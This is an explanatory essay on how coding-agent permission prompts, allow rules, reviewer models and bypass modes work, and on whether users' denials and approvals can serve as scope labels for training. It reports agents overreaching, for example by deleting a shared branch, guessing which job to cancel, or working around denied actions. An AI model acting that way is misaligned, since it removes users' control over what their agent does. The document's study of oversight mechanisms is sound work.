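# Permission Prompts and Auto-Approve Modes as Feedback on What an AI Agent May Do

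## What is a permission prompt, and what does it leave in the record?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by issuing tool calls in a loop and reading their results. A tool call is a request for one action, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a web request. The model only produces text, so the software around it, called the harness, picks out each request, runs it and returns the result to the model. The model then requests another action or ends the task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both work this way, and their main users are programmers.

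An agent of this kind can delete files and publish code, so the harness often pauses before a tool call to show a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse the call. Users can also tell the harness to ask less often, or never. The harness can store these choices in the session's trace, the record that also holds the user's messages, the model's output, and the tool calls and their results. Developers can train later models on traces, so a user's answer to a prompt may become feedback on what an agent is allowed to do. How useful that feedback is depends on what the user meant by the answer and how much work the agent does without a prompt.

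Suppose a programmer tells an agent working in a project to "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work in Git, the usual system for keeping versions of code. Some branches exist only on the programmer's own machine, and others are on a shared server, where colleagues may depend on them. The agent lists the branches and deletes `fix-login`, whose changes are already part of the main version. Then it finds that nobody has changed `release-1.4`, a branch on the server, for eight months, and it requests a command to delete that branch too.

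The scope of a task is the set of actions the user has authorised for it, explicitly or by implication. Deleting `fix-login` is almost certainly in scope, but deleting `release-1.4` is a less clear case. It is an old branch, but the programmer may have meant only local branches, and a company may keep a release branch untouched for years because customers still run that version. If the deletion is outside scope, it is overreach, which means an out-of-scope action taken in pursuit of the user's task and without hostile intent.

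The four words of the request don't settle the matter, and even a more capable model could not extract an answer from them. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue more generally in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that some security decisions depend on facts about the user that the request omits, so somebody has to supply them. A permission prompt is one way to collect the missing fact when it matters, from the person most likely to know it.

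### The settings, from least to most freedom

At its most cautious setting, the harness asks the user before every tool call that could change something. Allow rules are looser: they are stored settings that let matching tool calls run without a prompt. A reviewer model is looser still, and allows or blocks tool calls in the user's place. The loosest option is an ungated session, in which the user has switched off all checks and tool calls run with no prior check by a user or a reviewer model. An auto-approve mode is any setting under which the harness runs tool calls without asking the user, whether or not a reviewer model checks them.

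| Setting | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot CLI (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | Manual mode | `--ask-for-approval untrusted` | Prompt for each command |
| Allow rules | Rules such as `Bash(npm test)` | Prefix rules, session approvals | `--allow-tool` flags, session-wide permissions |
| Reviewer model | Auto mode | Auto-review | None listed |
| Skip all checks | `bypassPermissions` mode | `--yolo` | YOLO mode |

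The entries for Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, come from the survey by Wang and colleagues, who catalogued 21 production systems as of April 2026 and found some form of runtime approval in 15. They also reported that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That finding is out of date, because Claude Code now starts interactive terminal sessions in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Anthropic began this change in August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

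None of the settings does exactly what its name suggests. According to Anthropic's documentation of the permission modes, Manual mode still runs read-only commands and file reads inside the project without a prompt. `bypassPermissions` still obeys deny rules, which are stored settings that block matching calls, and by default it still stops before a command that would wipe the user's home directory. Among the intermediate modes, `acceptEdits` lets the agent change files and run a few ordinary file commands in the working directory, but other shell commands still prompt. `dontAsk` refuses every call that would otherwise have produced a prompt. Companies use it for automated jobs with nobody at the keyboard, so a trace can contain refusals that neither a person nor a reviewer model made.

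OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two settings that the user controls separately in Codex. The sandbox limits where commands can write and whether they can reach the network, and the operating system enforces these limits. The approval policy determines when Codex must ask for permission. With the usual preset, the agent works freely inside the project folder and asks before going beyond the sandbox. Git keeps its branches in a hidden folder called `.git`, which Codex makes read-only even when the agent can write to the rest of the project. Deleting `fix-login` should therefore bring up a prompt. Deleting `release-1.4` should bring up another, since the command needs the network and the preset keeps the network off.

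Codex's approval setting is separate from its sandbox, so a user can choose `--ask-for-approval never` and keep the sandbox. Codex then never asks for approval, but the operating system still blocks actions outside the sandbox. `--yolo`, short for `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, removes both protections. Anthropic describes Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands as separate from its permission modes, so a user can also skip the prompts there and still have the operating system limit where those commands write. By default, the agent can retry a command outside that sandbox, and `bypassPermissions` allows the retry without a prompt, but a strict sandbox mode disables such retries. The two products also use "auto" differently. Claude Code's "auto mode" uses a reviewer model, while Codex's "Auto" preset lets the agent work freely inside the sandbox and prompts the user when it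 needs to go outside.

All of these designs ask the person only after other checks have run. According to Anthropic's documentation for developers who build their own agents on Claude Code, the permission mode is checked before the allow rules, and either can settle a call before it reaches the function that would ask the user. Prompts therefore cover only the actions that earlier checks left undecided, which are not an even sample of what the agent does.

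### What the user can answer

The simplest prompt offers yes and no. Wang and colleagues found this in ChatGPT's Actions, the feature that lets ChatGPT call outside services. The most common design in their survey also lets the user say yes and have the harness apply that answer to later calls. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, offers approve, edit and reject. Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, lets users attach comments when they review its plan.

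A plain yes approves one call. In the example, it allows the harness to run `git branch -d fix-login` now, and a later reader of the trace can see that a user who had this command on the screen did not stop it. It does not give permission to delete any other branch.

When a user chooses "yes, and remember", the approval also covers future commands, and how many it covers depends on the product. In Claude Code, the option "Yes, and don't ask again for …" saves an allow rule to the user's personal settings, where it remains after the session ends. OpenAI (2026) describes a choice in Codex between approving an action once and approving "that type of action" for the session, but session approval in the source code is narrower than this wording suggests. In the change titled *feat: include available decisions in command approval requests*, it applies only to future commands that match exactly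 and run in the same folder. A user who approves `git branch -d fix-login` for the session has thus approved almost nothing beyond that command, whereas a Claude Code user who saves a rule for `git branch` has approved a whole family of commands. One therefore has to know which rule the harness wrote to tell what the user approved.

Remembered answers also accumulate. In the dominant pattern, which Wang and colleagues call "expand-only", each click widens the set of calls that run without a prompt, and users rarely narrow that set afterwards, even where the product lets them.

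A user's no is a denial, which stops the call before it runs. A reviewer model can also issue denials, so it matters who refused. A user's no doesn't by itself show the reason. The programmer may consider `release-1.4` off limits, want to check with a colleague first, or prefer to type the command by hand. Codex captures a little of this difference. *codex-cli-sdk 0.0.1*, a programming library for controlling Codex, lists two negative answers, neither of which includes a reason: "denied", after which the agent should try another approach, and "abort", which halts the agent until the user's next command.

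A user who explains, "Leave the server alone, support still uses release-1.4," states a limit in words that also applies to other branches on the server. An edit at the prompt can be nearly as useful, since it leaves two versions of the same action, the one the agent proposed and the one the user was willing to run. But people also edit commands to fix typos, so edits need to be interpreted with some care.

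Information theory offers a rough way to compare the bare answers. An answer that occurs with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so rare answers carry more. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. At that rate, a yes carries about 0.04 bits and a no about 5.1 bits. The average is 0.19 bits per answer, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. These figures measure only how surprising an answer is to someone who already knows the approval rate, not whether the user checked the request or clicked yes out of habit.

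What an approval means also depends on what the prompt showed. Wang and colleagues sorted prompts by how much they show. Some ask for permission with almost no context. Most coding agents print the raw command on a single line. A few add an explanation of the risk, and for file edits Claude Code shows a line-by-line comparison of the old and new text. They found that the fuller displays go with less common kinds of approval, such as the review of a whole plan, while the everyday command prompt shows the least. A prompt that reads `git push origin --delete release-1.4` does not show that the branch is eight months old or who relies on it. A user who approves it is relying on the text of the command and whatever they remember about the branch.

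### What the log keeps

Both products can export their activity through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending logs from one program to another. Companies use the exports to audit what agents do on their machines. These exports are the most detailed public description of what each harness stores about a permission decision, though they may differ from the records a developer would use to train a model.

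Claude Code writes an event called `tool_decision` whenever a tool call passes or fails its permission check. Anthropic's monitoring documentation gives the event two central fields. `decision` is either "accept" or "reject", and `source` has one of six values. In an interactive terminal session they mean the following:

| Source | What happened | Did a person judge this call? |
|---|---|---|
| `config` | A rule, the permission mode, an earlier session grant or the harmlessness of the tool decided it | No |
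| `hook` | A script installed to check tool calls returned the decision | Not directly |
| `user_permanent` | The user chose "Yes, and don't ask again for …" | Yes, and a rule was born |
| `user_temporary` | The user said yes once, or for the rest of the session on a file prompt | Yes |
| `user_abort` | The user dismissed the prompt without answering | Unclear; Claude Code treats it as a reject |
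| `user_reject` | The user chose "No" | Yes |

If the call runs, a second event, `tool_result`, records how long it took and whether it succeeded. A rejected call produces no `tool_result`, so a denial appears in the log as a request with no result, and anyone who collects only results will miss it.

The broadest value is `config`, and the event does not indicate which of its many causes applied. An allow rule that the user carefully wrote produces the same entry as a company-wide policy or a permission mode that lets everything through. `user_temporary` is less ambiguous, but it covers both a single approval and a grant for the whole session.

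The labels also depend on how the agent runs. In a terminal, `user_permanent` appears once, when the user makes the choice, and later calls that match the saved rule appear as `config`. In sessions that another program starts without an interactive terminal, those later calls also appear as `user_permanent`. In these sessions, a call that matches a deny rule in the user's personal settings appears as `user_reject`, even though nobody refused it at that moment. Versions before 2.1.216 also recorded some technical failures of the prompt as `user_reject`. A researcher who counted `user_reject` events across all sessions and versions would therefore overstate how often people said no.

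Some of what the user contributed is missing from the event or hard to find. By default the export leaves out the command itself, so a company can see that the user refused a shell command but not which one, unless an administrator turns on an additional setting. The decision event has no field for an explanation, so a reader has to look for any the user gave in the conversation, whose text the export also hides by default. When the permission decision rewrites a tool call, the event still reads "accept", but the parameters in `tool_decision` may differ from those in `tool_result`, and a reader can recover the edit by comparing them. Claude Code can also export how long a call waited for a permission decision, which would at least let a reader identify approvals that came too fast for anyone to have read the command.

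OpenAI's documentation describes a similar set of events for Codex, which exports them only if the user turns the feature on. `codex.tool_decision` records whether a call was approved or denied, and whether the decision came from configuration or the user. `codex.tool_result` records the call's duration, whether it succeeded, and a snippet of its output. A third event, `codex.conversation_starts`, includes the sandbox and approval policy in force when the session began. The source code also has a separate source value for reviewer models, which the documentation does not list. *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly* (gabec-openai, 2026), a code change from March 2026, labels approvals by the reviewer `automated_reviewer` and keeps `user` for people and `config` for settings.

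Anthropic's list of sources has no such value. Its definition of `config` includes decisions that follow from the active permission mode, so the reviewer's decisions in auto mode are presumably recorded under it.

### One task under four settings

The agent makes three tool calls in the cleanup task. It lists the merged branches, deletes `fix-login` on the programmer's machine, and tries to delete `release-1.4` on the server. The table shows what Claude Code's `tool_decision` events would contain for an interactive terminal session if the user, when asked, allowed the local deletion and refused the remote one, and the reviewer model did the same. The reviewer's entries depend on the interpretation of `config` just given.

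| Tool call | Manual mode | Allow rules | Reviewer model | All checks off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git branch --merged main` | accept, `config` | accept, `config` | accept, `config` | accept, `config` |
| `git branch -d fix-login` | accept, `user_temporary` | accept, `config` | accept, `config` | accept, `config` |
| `git push origin --delete release-1.4` | reject, `user_reject` | accept, `config` | reject, `config` | accept, `config` |

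The only human judgements are the two in the Manual column. The agent's first command needed no approval because it only reads. The user refused the third call, so the trace has no result for it and continues with whatever the agent did instead or whatever the user typed. If the user typed "only my local ones", that statement of scope covers every other branch on the server and is more useful than either click.

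If an allow rule covers the command, the programmer never sees a prompt. Suppose that some weeks earlier, while publishing a bug fix, the same person chose "don't ask again" for `git push`, and Claude Code saved the rule `Bash(git push *)`. In Git, deleting a branch on a server is a kind of push, so the old rule matches, the command runs, and `release-1.4` is deleted. The trace of the cleanup contains only `config`, while the programmer's decision to allow pushes is recorded in another session as `user_permanent` and was made about publishing a fix.

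If a reviewer model is in use, the harness sends it the two deletions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's default block list includes deleting a stateful resource that the agent did not create and the user did not name, so a block on deleting `release-1.4` is at least plausible. The agent then receives a reason, usually the name of the matching rule. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent receives the reviewer's rationale and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The trace then contains a considered refusal that may be correct, but it is based on a model's estimate of what the user wanted.

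After an action is blocked, the user's decisions can appear in the trace again. Claude Code lists blocked actions in a menu where the user can approve one for another try, and it goes back to prompting after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In Codex, the `/approve` command lets the user pick a recent denial and permit that exact action for one retry, which the reviewer still checks. These overrides are unusually informative because the user has looked at a specific refusal and disagreed with it.

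With all checks off, every call runs and has a result. The trace shows a short, successful session in which the agent deleted two branches. The record doesn't show whether the programmer would have refused the second deletion, unless the programmer noticed the loss and complained in a later message.

The allow-rule and all-checks-off columns are identical, so nobody could tell from Claude Code's decision events alone whether a user had approved pushes or approved everything. Anthropic also provides an event that records the old and new permission modes when a user switches mid-session, but a session that starts in `bypassPermissions` and stays there has no change to record. Codex makes the four cases easier to separate because its opening event includes the approval policy and its decision events record whether the user, the settings or the reviewer made the decision. In both products, an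 ungated session's decision events can show at most that nobody was asked.

### How a trace can train a model

Some users have agreed to let developers learn from their sessions. The August article by Anthropic, for instance, analyses sessions from accounts that opted in to data use for training and analysis, though it doesn't describe how such sessions enter training. In general, the two main routes are imitation and reinforcement learning. In imitation, the simpler route, developers select sessions they consider good and train the model to reproduce the agent's part in them. Training adjusts the model to raise log π(*a* | *h*), summed over the steps, where *h* is everything in the context before a given step, *a* is the action the agent took there, and π is the probability the model assigns to that action. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and a program computes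 a reward *R* from the outcome of each attempt, for example from whether the software's tests pass. In a basic version, training makes the actions in an attempt more likely when *R* is above the average for that task and less likely when it is below.

Either route needs labels that separate good examples from bad ones, which here means marking whether an action was in or out of scope. A user's denial could serve as such a label. An entry of "accept, `config`" is a much weaker candidate because it shows only that a setting let the call through. If developers select the session with all checks off because it finished the task, imitation teaches the model that "clean up old branches" calls for deleting `release-1.4`. In the Manual session, the refused request is still among the agent's actions, so a model that copies the whole session will also learn to make that request unless the developers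 remove the step or mark it as bad. In reinforcement learning, a reward that penalizes each stale branch left at the end would rank the session with all checks off above the Manual one, because the user's refusal would count only as a branch left undeleted.

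## What does a denial say about scope?

A user's denial appears to be an excellent label. The user saw a specific command, knew what they had asked for, and stopped the command before it took effect. Their judgment was therefore not influenced by hindsight, as a complaint about an already deleted branch would be. The trace already contains the action, its context and the denial, so a developer doesn't have to pay anyone to annotate them.

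Some experimental evidence supports this view. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The assigned tasks required 11 of the agent's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse every action refused 142 of 238 overreach requests (60%) but only about 6% of the required actions. About 87% of the actions they refused were overreach.

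That 87% depends heavily on the script, in which more than a third of the actions were overreach. Participants were about ten times as likely to refuse an overreach request as a required one, so a denial multiplies the odds that an action is out of scope by about ten. In the study, those odds started at 7 to 11 and rose to more than 6 to 1 after a denial. If only one request in a hundred were out of scope, the odds after a denial would be about 1 to 10, and roughly nine denials in ten would fall on actions the task called for. Programmers won't refuse at exactly these rates, since Claude Code users approve almost every prompt. But where overreach is rare, even a slight tendency to refuse legitimate actions can account for most denials.

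### Six reasons for the same click

In the branch example, the programmer could have refused to delete `release-1.4` for any of these reasons, and the log entry would be the same.

| Reason | What the programmer has in mind | What a model should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | "Old branches" meant the ones on this machine | A request like this does not cover branches on the server |
| In scope, poor method | The branch can go once the agent has saved a copy of its last state | Keep the goal and change the steps |
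| Too risky | The request may cover this branch, but colleagues could lose work | Make a backup or confirm before an action that is hard to undo |
| Unfamiliar | It isn't clear what this form of `git push` does | Explain the command and ask again |
| Badly timed | A colleague is publishing a fix from the branch today | The same deletion may be fine tomorrow |
| The user's own job | The programmer always deletes server branches by hand | Prepare the command and leave the last step to the user |

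"Out of scope" clearly warrants a scope label. "The user's own job" also marks a limit, but a narrower one, because the programmer wants the branch gone but has not authorised the agent to remove it. The other four reasons are weak evidence about whether the request covered the deletion. If a developer labelled all six as out of scope, the model might learn to leave server branches alone even when a user asks it to delete one by name.

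For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 about how they make these decisions. They then surveyed 115, of whom 107 went on to the questions about permissions. Of these, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task, which is essentially the scope reason. But 69.2% said they were less likely to grant a request to delete files, and deleting files is often part of the task.

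In the survey, 56.1% of respondents said they would never grant root access, meaning full administrative control of the machine, and 61.7% said the same of sensitive data. Suppose one of these users asks an agent to install system software, then refuses the root command that the installation needs. The installation was in scope, but the user is applying a standing rule about their machine. A model should apply that rule to the user's later tasks and should not treat the refusal as evidence that the user didn't want the software.

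Some interviewees prefer to do certain jobs themselves. One asks the agent why it wants to delete something and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it personally. Another would probably install drivers or change system settings by hand. Circumstances also matter. Among respondents, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, and 30.8% were more careful at work than on personal projects. The same person might therefore refuse a command at work and allow it on a personal project. These are self-reports from volunteers. The percentages count people who recognised a habit in themselves, so they do not measure what share of real denials each reason produces.

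Yan observed behaviour directly, though in a simulation with no real money or data at stake. Participants refused some actions far more often than others, even though all of them were outside the assigned task. Of the 34 participants who were asked to approve each action, 27 refused a public post announcing that the user was travelling, but only four refused a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. Either 22 or 23 refused each of the other five actions. If participants had considered only scope, these numbers should have been similar. They seem to have also weighed how much an action exposed them and how useful it looked.

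Yan therefore treats task authorisation and personal preference as separate standards. For instance, a task may require the agent to pay for an airport ride, but the user may still want it to ask first. A second group of participants turned their preferences into fixed rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Their "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions and 11 actions that the assigned task required, so about a quarter of the blocked actions were necessary.

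Developers' objections in ordinary conversation are similarly mixed. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which developers pushed back against a coding agent. An episode could have more than one label. The agent had gone beyond the stated scope in 10.2% of episodes, written faulty code in 17.8% and misread what the developer wanted in 27.0%. In the largest category, at 38.3%, it had violated an explicit constraint. Some of these violations concern scope, such as running a destructive command without authorisation, but others do not, such as continuing to ask for confirmation after the developer had said to stop. The share of objections about scope is therefore probably above 10%, but the categories do not show how far above. The count also omits users who silently rejected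 something.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify why users interrupted Claude Code in 500,000 cases. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, hanging or excessive, 7% when users wanted to take the next step themselves, and 5% when they had changed the requirements. Stopping an agent mid-task is different from refusing a tool call, but users could easily deny a call for the same reasons.

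The user's next message is the natural place to look for the reason behind a bare denial. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers and found pushback against the agent's output in 45.7% of turns, compared with interruptions in 4.5%. They sorted the pushback into corrections, rejections and failure reports. Since users object in words this often, some bare denials should have an explanation nearby.

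It matters why a user objected, because the objection itself may not apply to an agent that acts differently. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) describe a user who scolds an agent for committing a code change (saving it to the project's history) too early, which would make no sense to an agent that waits. They therefore built a simulated user from each recording, based on the outcomes the person wanted, their criteria for accepting work, and the conditions that led to each request.

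To test whether the simulated user reproduced the real user's reasons, they replayed 89 sessions with two agents, one told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and the other to avoid them. If it did, the second agent should have completed more of the work with fewer corrections. The second agent won 66.3% of the comparisons, with ties counting as half a win. With a simulated user that followed a conditional script of the recorded messages, it won 55.6%, which was not distinguishable from chance. Modelling the user's reasons therefore helped tell the two agents apart, while repeating the recorded objections did not. The reconstruction was still rough, since in about half the replays the simulated user demanded extra work that the real user had never requested.

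### One action or a whole approach

Even when a denial is definitely about scope, it leaves open how much the user has ruled out. Salerno and colleagues ask what "deny" means when an agent has another way to do the task. Suppose an agent asks to read a file of passwords and the user says no. The user may object only to opening that file, in which case the agent could continue another way, perhaps by asking the user to log in. Or the user may want the agent to stay away from anything that requires those passwords. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems offer separate answers for the two cases.

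The denied deletion of `release-1.4` has the same ambiguity, because a program can also delete a branch through GitHub's API. The denial might cover only the `git push` command, or it might cover deleting the branch by any means, including the API. Neither reading is a safe default for a label. A narrow label would leave a model free to use the API to delete a branch the programmer wanted to keep, while a broad one would teach it to give up on a deletion the programmer wanted done more carefully.

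One interviewee ran into this problem while debugging with Codex. After the interviewee refused several requests, the agent eventually stopped asking and carried on. "It worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do," the interviewee said. Salerno and colleagues point out that continuing after a denial does not prove an agent broke a limit, since it may have found an acceptable alternative. The interviewee could not tell which had happened.

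Existing products already build in an interpretation of a denial's scope. Codex responds to a plain "denied" by inviting the agent to try something else, which treats the refusal as applying to one action. When the reviewer model in Claude Code's auto mode blocks a call, the agent is told to look for a safer path without routing around the block, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This instruction is meant to preserve the broader limit, but the agent still has to judge which alternatives count as routing around the block.

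The programmer's later answers can show whether they objected to the outcome or the method. If they also refuse to let the agent make the deletion through GitHub's web interface, they probably objected to the outcome. They objected to the method if they approve the deletion after the agent has saved a copy. Several answers about related actions are therefore much more useful than one, provided that the alternatives also trigger a prompt.

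### What a single denial leaves out

A denial shows that one action is not allowed, but not which other actions are also ruled out. The two branches in the example differed in location, name, whether their changes were known to be merged, and who might depend on them. A rule based on any of those differences would fit both of the programmer's answers. If the programmer had also approved deleting a merged branch on the server, location alone could not have been the reason for the denial. But the harness asks about whatever the agent happens to try, and nobody chooses the questions to work out the programmer's rule.

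The refused call may also be the wrong step to label as the mistake. Anthropic describes an incident in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. If a user refuses that deletion, the mistake was the agent's earlier guess about which job the user meant. A model that learned only to avoid the deletion could keep guessing which job a user means from similar names.

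In 44.1% of the episodes where an agent misread the developer's intent, Tang and colleagues traced the misunderstanding to a request that left out something important. Such causes are hard to establish even when the conversation is available. Two researchers who independently labelled the same 100 episodes agreed on the form of the problem 79% of the time, but on its cause only 65%.

A denial also prevents anyone from learning what the action would have done. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies this difficulty in settings such as bail. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge grants release, so the outcome is missing for everyone the judge detains. The released defendants are not a random sample, because the judge chose them.

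The same gap appears in permission records. Let *X* be what the trace contains about a request, *D* the user's answer (1 if the call ran), and *Y* whether the action did harm. A developer who wants to predict harm needs P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the probability of harm for any such request. The traces supply only P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), the probability among requests that users allowed. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain why the usual statistical corrections may fail here. Those corrections give extra weight to the rare observed cases that resemble the missing ones, which works only if every kind of case has some chance of being observed. If users always refuse one kind of request, there are no such cases to reweight, and a model can only extrapolate. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems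 when humans make the decisions*, notes a related weakness in evaluation, which is that the available data come from the same decision process that the new system is supposed to improve.

The comparison with bail fits some denials better than others. A judge who detains a defendant relies on a forecast that can be wrong, but a programmer who meant only local branches can refuse the deletion of `release-1.4` without forecasting anything. The deletion is out of scope because the programmer did not authorise it, even if nobody would ever have missed the branch. The unobserved outcome matters more when the user refused because the action seemed risky or unfamiliar, since nobody finds out whether the caution was warranted, and a model that imitates it may repeat a mistake.

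One partial remedy uses disagreement between decision-makers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) starts from the observation that when one person's decision leaves an outcome unobserved, another person's decision might have revealed it. Some programmers let agents delete stale release branches, for example, and their traces contain the results. But the remedy suits courts better than coding agents, because judges in one court apply the same law to comparable defendants, while each programmer sets the scope of their own task and a trace seldom shows who depends on a branch.

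De-Arteaga and colleagues instead use agreement among decision-makers, treating a refusal as the true label when people refuse that kind of case almost every time. They tested the method on records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. They counted refusals as consistent when the predicted chance of investigation was below 5%. With partly simulated labels, a model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on the calls that staff confidently screened out, and adding the consistent refusals corrected this. With the real labels, overall performance hardly changed, probably because few calls fell below the threshold.

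Permission decisions may not be consistent enough either. When Yan's participants decided on each action separately, they refused the public post most often, but only 79% of them refused it, well short of 95%. Agreement might be higher within one user's own history or for extreme requests, such as the request to delete the entire C drive that an interviewee of Salerno and colleagues received. Even then, consistent refusals could come from a shared misconception, a possibility that De-Arteaga and colleagues left for later work.

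### Refused plans and refused actions

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user's approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans and 3% of individual permission requests. By the measure used earlier for bare answers, an answer to a plan carries about 0.96 bits on average, five times the 0.19 bits for an answer to a permission prompt.

Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely. That is plausible, but the comparison is not controlled. Most permission prompts are probably for routine commands that users should approve, while a plan contains many choices that a user could dispute. People may also ask for plans mainly on difficult tasks, where a first proposal is more likely to need changes.

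The better argument for plans is that they show the user the whole approach before any of it runs, while a prompt shows one command, often without its purpose. A plan for the branch cleanup might be to list the merged branches, delete the local ones, and delete every server branch that nobody has changed for six months. If the programmer replies "skip the server", that rules out the server part of the plan, whichever command the agent would have used. If the programmer accepts the rest, the trace contains both permitted and forbidden steps, which helps to locate the boundary between them.

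Without an explanation from the user, a rejected plan can be harder to interpret than a rejected command. The rejection doesn't show which step the user objected to, and the user may have disliked the order of the work or the design of the software rather than the scope. Users rejected 39% of plans, so many of them are probably treating the first plan as a draft. Developers would need the user's comments, or a comparison of the rejected plan with the accepted one, before they could label which steps were out of scope.

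### From denials to confirmed labels

At a 3% refusal rate, a million permission prompts produce 30,000 denials, but confirmed examples of overreach are much rarer. When Anthropic tested the reviewer model for auto mode, it had 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its employees' work and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but only 52 real cases of what it calls "overeager" actions. It selected these from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or somebody had flagged it later. According to Anthropic, the set is small because each example requires Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to capture and label the attempt.

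The set has 52 examples, so one case changes any measured rate by almost two percentage points. It also focuses on dangerous actions, so it probably contains little of the milder overreach that one interviewee described to Salerno and colleagues, such as extra files and an unrequested change to a project's introductory README page. Anthropic says it will keep expanding the set.

Written objections are a larger source. Tang and colleagues classified 10.2% of episodes, or about 1,640, as going beyond the stated scope, all of them from sessions that developers had made public. These users objected to something the agent had already done, so their traces often contain the result that a denial would have prevented. The labels are less certain, however, because they were assigned by a language model that matched the researchers' agreed answers on the form of the problem 84% of the time.

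## What does an approval say about scope?

Developers who want more labels than denials provide might use approvals, which are far more common. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. If every approval showed that an action was in scope, a million prompts at the August rate would yield about 970,000 positive examples.

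A high approval rate doesn't show that users are careless, because most prompts concern routine commands. If one request in 200 were out of scope, a user who read every prompt and refused only those requests would approve 99.5% of them, more than the 97% that Claude Code users approve. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands, but it takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex. The rise from 93% could mean that agents made fewer bad requests or that users read fewer prompts.

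Approvals were similarly ambiguous in *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a code review study of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project) from coding agents. These reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. They also left 22% fewer comments per review, which Yu and colleagues interpreted as habituation, a weakening response to something seen repeatedly. But the study did not measure the quality of the agents' code. If the code had improved, attentive reviewers would also have approved more and commented less.

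Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. People who carefully review the agent's code were about as likely as everyone else to approve at least one kind this way (61% against 67%, a gap that could be chance), so collecting approvals only from them would not help much. Yet 51% of respondents said they step in when an agent changes more than they requested, so many of them care about scope even if their approvals don't reflect it. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

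### A dangerous command among routine ones

One way to test whether people read prompts is to show them one they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. They changed only the text, so approving it did no damage.

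Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer model in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and its rate stayed flat regardless of session length. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had refused. Both allowed the remaining 110.

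These numbers come from an environment built for the study, where testers risked nothing by approving commands carelessly. People working on their own projects could lose files, and they know better which ones matter. Anthropic published the result in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. It also did not report how often the testers refused ordinary commands. Some of the 143 might have refused for reasons unrelated to the danger.

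A dangerous command is also not necessarily out of scope, since the user may have asked for it. The experiment tested whether people notice a command that would be wrong in almost any session. Out-of-scope commands are often harder to notice because they resemble the work the user asked for.

A browser game offers some support for this. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players made 409,000 decisions under time pressure about whether to approve or deny an agent's commands. They approved 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that wipes the whole disk, but 35.0% of those that the game's author classed as scope violations, such as reading a file of cloud credentials. A familiar name was the most effective disguise. Players approved `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time, although the agent's history, just above the prompt, showed that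 the script sent data to an outside server.

The players caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, but they had been warned about threats, which made up about a third of the commands they saw. They also often refused harmless commands, such as `rm -rf dist/`, which deletes old build files and which they blocked 45% of the time. The miss rates therefore don't apply to ordinary work, though the gap between the two categories may still apply.

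### Overreach that people approved

Yan measured scope more directly, because seven of the 18 actions in the simulated day fell outside the assigned task. The study, run in August 2026 with 113 participants, compared three permission designs. In one group, 34 people decided on every action. Another 44 people worked with a model that allowed some actions and sent them the rest, including all seven that fell outside the task. The remaining 35 wrote standing rules in advance.

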